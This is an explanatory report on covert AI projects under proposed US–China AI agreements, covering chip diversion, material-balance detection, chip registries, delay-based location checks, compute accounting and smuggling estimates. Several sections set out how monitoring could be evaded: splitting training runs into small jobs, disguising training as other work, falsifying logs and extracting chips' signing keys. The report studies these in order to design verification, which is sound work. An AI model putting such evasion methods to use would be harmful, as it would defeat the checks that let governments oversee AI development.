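# Covert AI projects: how resources could be diverted to them, how they could be detected in time, and what that means for risk

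## What a covert AI project is and when it would matter

A covert AI project is AI development that a state or organisation hides from parties entitled to know about it under an agreement. The idea comes from arms control. If the United States and China agreed to limit advanced AI, either could keep back some computing hardware, researchers and money and continue development in secret, and each would have to judge whether the other was doing so. Much of the dispute over whether such an agreement could work is about how large a hidden project could be and how long it could stay hidden.

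### Chips, and why agreements count them

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers adjust billions of numerical values inside a model until it performs well. For a leading model, this takes more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many simple multiplications at once, and a large data centre may hold hundreds of thousands of them. The H100, which the American company Nvidia began to sell in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training and draws up to 700 watts. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The measure is rough because a big training run also depends on a chip's memory and how fast it passes data to other chips, and chips of equal arithmetic speed can differ in both.

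An AI developer needs computing power, or "compute", as well as data, skilled people and good algorithms. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which a person can memorise, because chips have to be manufactured, bought and supplied with electricity. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to one of the proposals described below, argues for counting chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies can design AI chips (he names Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China) and few factories can make them, and he judges all of these firms to be within reach of the US or Chinese government. He adds that most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much power.

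### Two proposed agreements

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, published the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", which it described in its announcement as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

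The deal has to work between parties who expect each other to cheat, and most of its measures concern chips. The two governments first take joint control of new supply by ordering designers and factories to deliver only to licensed customers and placing auditors in the factories. They then locate existing chips, finding large data centres by their size and the remaining chips through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, which the authors call whitesites, where each side can use auditors and monitoring equipment to check what the other's chips are doing. The monitoring equipment is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years of work. He reports that the authors think they could track down about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A cheating state could use the rest.

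Under Plan A, both countries continue developing AI under a shared limit on capabilities, which they raise in step. They pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe. The total stock of chips keeps growing throughout, but the governments hold back progress in algorithms because, as one author explained in a reply to a reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, new algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects.

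The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a stricter agreement. Also led by the United States and China, it would prevent developers from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. The parties would register and monitor every cluster of chips above 16 H100e, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Sixteen H100s cost perhaps half a million dollars, a small purchase for a company or a university. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about five years to complete a single run of 10^24 operations. The registration limit is therefore far below the number of chips a forbidden training run would need in practice. This gives inspectors a margin against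 someone who splits a large stock of chips into small clusters, but it also gives them many more sites to watch.

A breach is not necessarily dangerous. A laboratory that failed to register 20 chips would violate the MIRI draft, but it would not endanger anyone with those chips alone.

### What does and does not count as covert

An agreement can also fail through open withdrawal, which Alexander's account of Plan A treats as the bigger risk of moving too slowly. His precedents are New START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear arms, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. In both cases the other parties knew at once that the limits had gone and could respond. A covert project removes that warning, but it can use only what its owners managed to hide, whereas a state that withdraws openly keeps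 everything in its declared sites. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, has criticised Plan A for this reason. He calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly use it for forbidden research if the regime broke down. Better detection of hidden chips would not reduce that risk.

Smuggling chips past export controls is different from diverting them in breach of an AI agreement, though both can be called "diversion". The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the rule, uses the word for schemes that get chips past it. China never accepted this American rule and has no obligation to report the chips that arrive, which may well end up doing ordinary commercial work. Under an AI agreement, diversion would mean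 moving chips, computing time, people or money out of declared or ordinary use and into a covert project. Smuggling could still contribute to such a project because it adds to what analysts call unaccounted compute, meaning chips that should exist according to the records but that nobody has located. A government could later draw on that stock.

A company may also hide its progress from its own government. With no agreement in force, this is commercial secrecy or at worst a breach of domestic law, and the model usually runs in a data centre whose location is known. Under an agreement, a company that trained a forbidden model at an unregistered site would be running a covert project whether or not its government knew. A government that did not know would have strong reason to look, and could use police, tax records and subpoenas to do so. The proposals concentrate on the harder case, in which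 the state itself hides the project and can use those same powers to protect it.

### Two periods in which others could find it

A covert project has to gather its resources before it can use them, and the two stages leave different traces. During diversion, chips disappear from sales and inventory records, money moves without a clear purpose, and specialists leave their jobs. Once the project is operating, it occupies a building, draws power, gives off heat, and employs people who know what they are working on. Diversion is short, while operation can last for years, but the records of diversion survive, so an investigator may find a discrepancy long after the chips have moved.

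A state's legal position also differs before and after the deal. The AI Futures Project modelled a Chinese diversion effort that starts one year before the deal. A state that sets chips aside in that year breaks no promise until it signs and hands over an incomplete declaration. Evidence from before the signing can still expose the lie if someone collected it at the time, but neither side has a right to inspect anything during that year.

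How the others can respond also depends on when they find out. If they learn of a diversion early, they can demand to see the missing chips before anyone has trained a model on them. If they learn of a project only once it is running, they have to find the site and deal with any models it has already finished and perhaps copied elsewhere.

### Relevance and timely detection

For half a century, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a version of this problem in verifying that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its standard agreement gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early discovery. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to build a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets a deadline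 for detecting the diversion of each kind of material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

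The deadlines are loosely based on the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Low-enriched uranium gets a year because the state would still have to enrich it. But the IAEA estimates that converting plutonium that is already metal takes seven to ten days, so detection within the one-month goal could still come too late if the rest of the weapon were ready. Critics have also long held that a skilled weapons designer needs much less than 8 kg of plutonium. States accept the figures as conventions for planning inspections.

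A covert AI project becomes relevant when it could produce AI that changes the balance of power or causes a catastrophe. This point corresponds to the finished bomb in a covert nuclear project. Detection is timely if it leaves the other parties enough time before that point to check the evidence, consult each other and apply pressure. If *d* is the time from the project's start until they detect it, *t* the time from its start until it becomes relevant, and *r* the time they need to respond, detection is timely when *d* + *r* < *t*. For example, if a project would become relevant after five years and the other parties need one year to respond, they have to detect it within the first four years, and finding it in the fifth would probably not help.

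Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, partly because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, whereas the physics that determines how much plutonium a bomb needs does not change. If the compute requirement halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now would take 12,500 in three years. People disagree about how far this could go. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant argued that researchers would probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and concluded that limits on giant data centres cannot be enough. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that roughly 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If the first participant is right, no chip limit would stay safe for long, but the second view allows for a limit that the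 parties would have to lower over time.

A threshold in chips also means little without an assumption about how long the chips run undetected. A small cluster that runs for four years can do as much arithmetic as one four times its size that runs for one year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium remain eight kilograms over time.

How much a covert project matters also depends on how much AI hardware everyone else has. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage if the declared sites hold many millions and their owners may use them for strong, supervised systems. The same cluster could be decisive if the parties had dismantled most of the world's AI hardware. The deal's starting date matters too. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the deal begins after AI systems have largely taken over AI research,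 because a hidden project would then start with those systems. Alexander reports the Plan A team's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade, but the team also writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

Governments could still settle on a conventional figure, as they did for plutonium. MIRI's proposal of 16 chips is roughly of that kind, and it is set low so that an error in the estimate does less harm. There is also no negotiation in which governments could settle on a figure.

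### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

At the end of November 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. The two governments had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, and made it a standing arrangement during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. The published terms are limited. Both sides agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of what the United States calls "super intelligence" and China calls AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted by ChinaTechNews (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

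Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to set up a way to notify each other of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems, but did not expect comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

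The November meetings added statements of intent. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the following week and announced on 20 November that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would contain or when negotiators would work them out. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone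 would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same period the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

No published commitment from these talks requires either country to declare its chips, register its data centres or admit inspectors. A secret American or Chinese AI programme today would be ordinary state secrecy and would not breach any agreement between them. A government that thinks a treaty is likely within a few years can already choose which chips to leave out of its eventual declaration. The other side would have to detect the omission using records that companies and agencies keep for other purposes, above all figures on how many chips the factories made and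 who bought them.

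## How many chips could be diverted, and how they would be counted

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began a competent effort one year before the Plan A deal, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute out of the deal when it starts, without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project gives this range an 80 per cent chance of containing the true share. A reader who quoted the estimate in a forum discussion of the plan gave the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

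The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It would miss more chips if it obtained Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records late or had too few people to follow them up. The United States could also have strong suspicions without "unambiguous evidence". American analysts might know that hundreds of thousands of chips were missing but be unable to prove that China had them. The figure of 1.5 million also describes only the first day. One of the plan's authors replied to the reader that it comes before any allowance for detection, so China could still lose those chips if someone found them later.

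In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has a smaller stock of about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's stock is used for AI research and development. The project therefore has about one four-hundredth of the world's compute, or one two-hundredth of the compute used for AI research and development. On the same base, 1.5 million H100e would be 0.75 per cent of the world total, and the interval of 200,000 to 2.8 million would be 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

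### Shares of the world's chips and of China's

These percentages are easy to confuse with the 98.5 per cent in Alexander's summary of the plan on Astral Codex Ten. The summary gives that figure first as the proportion of existing chips that the two governments could track down, and a few paragraphs later as the proportion of China's chips that the United States could be sure were in monitored sites. If China held a tenth of the 200 million H100e, the remaining 1.5 per cent would leave 3 million H100e unaccounted for under the first definition and 300,000 under the second.

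The AI Futures interval is a share of world compute. If China held a tenth of that compute, the median of 1.5 million H100e would be 7.5 per cent of China's total. The 98.5 per cent is the share of chips that investigators can find, whoever has them. The rest would include chips that their owners had resold or scrapped without keeping a record, and perhaps only a small part would be in a covert project.

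Both figures depend on better records than the public has today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a public database's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The database's compilers traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. They attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total and several times the upper end of the AI Futures interval. Many of those chips, however, may be doing ordinary work outside China.

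They treat this million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound holds only if the companies that bought the traced chips still have them. A state could take chips from a well-documented company as well as from an obscure one, and an invoice for 200,000 chips would not show that they had been taken. The same public research, which looked only for large facilities, had matched just 15 per cent of the world's chips to a particular building.

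### Where the hidden chips could come from

A state could make chips without declaring them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes secret factories from undeclared machines inside declared factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible for now, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Hidden output from a known factory would conflict with records of the silicon wafers, machine time and high-bandwidth memory used to make it. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of this memory, a component of AI chips: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

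Outsiders already estimate Chinese production from such inputs, with wide margins of error. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. But AI chip output depends on how much of this capacity SMIC uses for AI chips, which outsiders have to guess.

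The proportion of chips that work is also uncertain. The Wccftech article *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei holds more than 2 million processor dies that TSMC made before US sanctions. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so the stock is enough for about a million chips, of which roughly 75 per cent work after assembly. If Huawei raised that rate to 85 per cent but kept reporting 75, its declared output would omit about 100,000 working chips. Inspectors could check the reported rate by asking to see the defective chips.

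Imported chips leave a record abroad. If a state bought them through intermediaries, the manufacturer's accounts would list them as deliveries to some customer, and an auditor who visited that customer would find fewer chips than it had bought. Intermediaries have already moved many chips past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025.

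A state could also report working chips as broken or destroyed. If 5 per cent of a chip model normally fails each year, a state that owned 2 million of them and reported 7 per cent could divert 40,000 a year. The reports would conflict with the model's failure rates elsewhere, and there would be no remains to inspect. Requiring inspectors to see each chip before its owner scraps it would prevent most of this diversion.

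Older chips are harder to account for. The manufacturer's records show the original sale, but a chip may have been resold several times since. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it "can't track individual resales of products sold years ago", and added that small quantities of second-hand chips raise no national security concern. Under an agreement, the concern would be that a state had collected many small quantities.

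An investigator can use a contradiction between two records only if someone outside the diverting state's control holds one of them. Domestic production is therefore the most troubling source of chips in the long run. China's purchases from Nvidia leave records in California and Taiwan, but China controls its own chip factories and their records.

### Balancing the records

Nuclear inspectors bring such records together in a material balance. They add up the material that should be present, subtract what they can find, and investigate the difference. For the chips in one country, the calculation would be:

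unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − documented losses − located chips

For example, a country might start with 12 million H100e, make 5 million, import 4 million, export none and document the loss of 1 million. It should then have 20 million. If inspectors locate 19.4 million, 600,000 are missing.

That gap might mean a diversion or just a shipment that someone recorded twice. The inspectors need to know the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance mistake in the total. They also have to decide how often they will tolerate a false alarm. If they accept one in 5 per cent of cases where nobody has cheated, and the mistakes follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution, they should raise the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors.

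If 20 million H100e are on record and the standard error is 1 per cent, or 200,000, the alarm level is about 329,000. If a state diverts 500,000, the gap will average 500,000 and exceed the alarm level about 80 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 3 per cent, or 600,000, the alarm level rises to 987,000. The same diversion is then well below the alarm level and sets off the alarm only when chance errors widen the gap enough, about 21 per cent of the time. In general, for a diversion *D* and a standard error *σ*, the chance of an alarm is Φ(*D*/*σ* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*.

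| H100e on record | Standard error | Alarm if 500,000 diverted | Alarm if 1.5 million diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1% (200,000) | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 20 million | 3% (600,000) | 21% | 80% |
| 200 million | 1% (2 million) | 8% | 19% |
| 200 million | 0.1% (200,000) | 80% | nearly 100% |

The inspectors' work gets much harder as the world's stock grows. With 200 million H100e on record and an error of 1 per cent, they would flag a diversion of 500,000 only 8 per cent of the time, barely more often than they would raise a false alarm. To get back to 80 per cent, they would have to cut the error to 0.1 per cent. They could instead keep a separate balance for each country. If the suspected state should have 20 million of the 200 million, mistakes in the inventories of American cloud companies would not affect its balance, but any mistake about how many chips crossed its border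 still would.

Nuclear material accounting is a discouraging precedent at large scale. At a plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one, whereas they have to measure plutonium that is dissolved in liquid or stuck in pipes. Errors in accounting for chips come mainly from missing or false paperwork and would shrink as the parties built up a complete register.

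Assuming a bell curve probably overstates how well inspectors could detect diversion in the early years. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a wrong assumption about a factory's yield distorts every month's figures in the same direction. A state that knew how the other side made its estimates could also keep its diversion within the margin of error.

### Why larger and later diversions are easier to see

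With 20 million H100e on record and an error of 3 per cent, increasing the diversion from 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e raises the chance of an alarm from 21 to 80 per cent. A bigger diversion also needs more sellers, shipments and storage, and any of these may expose it even if the national totals look normal.

If a state sets chips aside years before a deal, nobody is keeping a register, but there are fewer chips to take. If each of today's 20.2 million chips counts as one H100e, hiding 1.4 per cent of them now would give the state about 280,000 H100e, only 0.14 per cent of the 200 million in the scenario's 2029. To hold a substantial share at the start of the deal, it would have to divert recent chips, whose sales records would be fresh. If talks were already under way, foreign intelligence agencies would also have reason to watch what the state was buying.

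Once the agreement is in force, a register lists every declared chip. If one is diverted, a specific chip is missing from a specific place, which is much stronger evidence than a slight excess in a national total.

### Registries and location checks

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how governments could keep a registry of AI chips. Each country reports its AI data centres and the chips inside them, and the owners update the registry when chips move or change owners. Inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If chips could be removed and returned between visits, the parties would add cameras and guards. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with existing technology but politically difficult, because countries would have to admit foreign inspectors.

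Random sampling is an effective way to detect the removal of registered chips. If 1 per cent of the chips listed at a site are missing, an inspector who picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99^300). That chance is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The operator could copy a missing chip's serial number onto another chip, so inspectors would need to identify each sampled chip electronically as well as read its label.

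A sample drawn from the registry cannot include unregistered chips, which are the ones the AI Futures estimate covers. In its commentary on its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI concludes that the parties could verifiably consolidate most AI chips, but that it would be a significant challenge to give each side justified confidence that the other has no secret project with undeclared chips.

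Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to contain AI chips, while fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced chips. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several distant sites, so no single building would have to look important. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A hidden project would then be limited to the chips it had at the start, minus any that broke down.

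Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone cheating could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer.

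The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server, which would respond in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a capable state with physical access, and they think better-protected designs would take at least two years. A quicker option is to put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, and installation would require access to every chip. Each government would also have to be confident that the other had not built a secret weakness into the device.

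### Diverting computing time

A state could divert computing time without moving any chips. Inspectors would find every chip in its rack, and the material balance would show none missing. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for.

Scher and Thiergart call their approach compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a log of its jobs, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. How much the inspectors must verify depends on the limit on training runs. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent of top speed, a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 690,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of that total. If inspectors verified 99 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 1 per cent would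 still be enough for twelve such runs. If the limit were 10^26, one run would take about 8 per cent of the year's chip-hours, so verifying 99 per cent would be enough at that site.

If the world's declared sites held 200 million H100e and 0.1 per cent of their time escaped verification, the unverified time would equal 200,000 H100e running all year, as much as the low end of the AI Futures estimate for hidden chips. Tracking down the last hidden chips would therefore help little unless the parties monitored the declared ones about as closely.

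Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. An operator might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the far larger updates that the groups would need to exchange to train a big model together.

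A chip's power use, temperature and similar readings could also reveal whether it is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest of the workloads it had not been trained on, including disguised ones, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent, and the low end is worse than a coin toss. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. A state that owns the chips would try to, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

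### Splitting a run into small jobs

A developer who rents chips could try to split a training run into jobs too small to trigger a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid reporting rules. The developer might run the jobs one after another, each picking up the partly trained model from the last, or at the same time under several accounts or with several cloud companies. It might also disguise training as, for example, a weather simulation.

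They propose that cloud companies compare each job with three thresholds: its total number of operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines. A job that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, and they suggest 10^24 where the law requires a report at 10^26. The companies would then add up each customer's potential training jobs, including jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the sum reaches the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years, they would refer the customer for inspection. Twenty jobs of 5 × 10^24 operations from one customer would each go unreported under the law, but together they reach 10^26, so the company would refer the customer.

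The argument that this would work is that splitting a run does not reduce the total computing it needs, and a disguise can only add activity. Yonadav Shavit proved a related result in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for a scheme in which chips occasionally save a record of what they are training and inspectors later examine a sample of chips. Under that scheme, spreading a forbidden run over more chips does not lower the chance of catching it, because the total chip time, and with it the number of saved records, stays the same.

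Seferis and Fist identify one technical failure, a training method that lets separate jobs work with almost no communication between them. The experiments they cite cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, but used only small models and 32 H100s at four locations. They argue that at the scale of a frontier model, even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and regular enough to notice.

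Seferis and Fist's proposal also assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share information with each other or with a regulator. It builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Lennart Heim and colleagues, which describes split jobs as relatively easy to spot within one company but much harder to spot across several, where commercial secrecy and competition law are obstacles. A government could also rent through front companies that appear unrelated, which would keep each customer's total small.

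These checks would be most useful against a state that rented chips abroad. In its own territory, the state could order cloud companies to falsify their logs, so the other party would need inspectors or tamper-resistant hardware inside the data centres.

A state with unregistered chips could likewise spread one training run over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that facilities become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100e, and a stock of 500,000 would fill 50 sites of that size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, though, judges it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, because the sites have to communicate and inspectors who found one might therefore find evidence that led to the others. That seems reasonable for a private group facing a hostile government, but less convincing for a state that owns the telephone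 network and decides where inspectors may go.

### The objection that this is mass surveillance

Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove what code they were running. The chips would eventually contain software that let either Washington or Beijing stop them. Several critics have called these rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules apply to an industry and would hardly affect private individuals.

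He compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but he does not think they have made the United States a police state. He adds that in January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared, the Trump administration imposed some comparable rules, including a requirement that chipmakers verify their customers' identities, and that hardly anyone noticed.

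Phones and laptops would stay outside the system because their chips are far weaker. Alexander cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. He concedes that AI chips might become a few per cent more expensive, and that the industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated in the country. He also concedes that if the output of consumer devices nearly doubled, governments might have to tax or cap it until manufacturers redesigned the chips. After 2030, Plan A would also ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

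The reply is persuasive for a registry that covers expensive chips in large data centres. It is weaker if the limit has to fall as technology improves. Alexander concedes in his introduction to Plan A that stopping such progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". MIRI's limit of 16 chips would already cover university departments. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed also go beyond hardware and would have governments monitor where AI researchers work.

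## What chip smuggling to China shows about undetected diversion

The only large body of evidence on missing AI chips comes from smuggling into China in breach of US export controls. The smugglers were businesses and brokers seeking profit. A state with a covert project would have other aims and far greater means, but like the smugglers, it would have to obtain hardware that other people had made and recorded, and keep those people from learning where it went.

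### Two ways to estimate the total

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Specific public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and Epoch inferred the rest.

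Epoch made two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route. The first counts chips at diversion, when they leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch listed the allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model more than twice as fast as an H100. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total: 141,000 H100e in the case against people linked to the server maker Super Micro, and 111,000 that may be missing from the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

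Epoch then allows for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that has become known. Nobody has measured that share. Guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch uses a central value of 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60).

A rough version of the calculation uses middle values. If three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, all the cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If that was a quarter of all smuggling, the total was about 610,000. Epoch's own simulation, which draws each uncertain value at random many times, gives a median of 530,000.

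The second estimate starts with resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them online. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It raises the upper figure for the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It also adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

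The two estimates roughly agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and reach a buyer. Epoch averages random draws from both, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. They are not fully independent, because both estimates rely on investigative journalism and five cases appear in both lists.

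### The earlier estimate for 2024

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had tried this a year before. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That looks far below Epoch's 660,000, but it covers one year and counts chips of every speed equally. Epoch published the figures side by side, with 90 per cent intervals:

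| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

For the same year, Epoch's count of chips is only about a quarter higher. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were A100s, an older and slower model. Most of the difference between the headline figures comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips, many of them B200s.

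The agreement between the Epoch and CNAS estimates for 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work and used several of the same assumptions, including the number of dealers.

### How three cases came to light

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when a court in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Super Micro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and many of the servers went on to China. Servers worth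 at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

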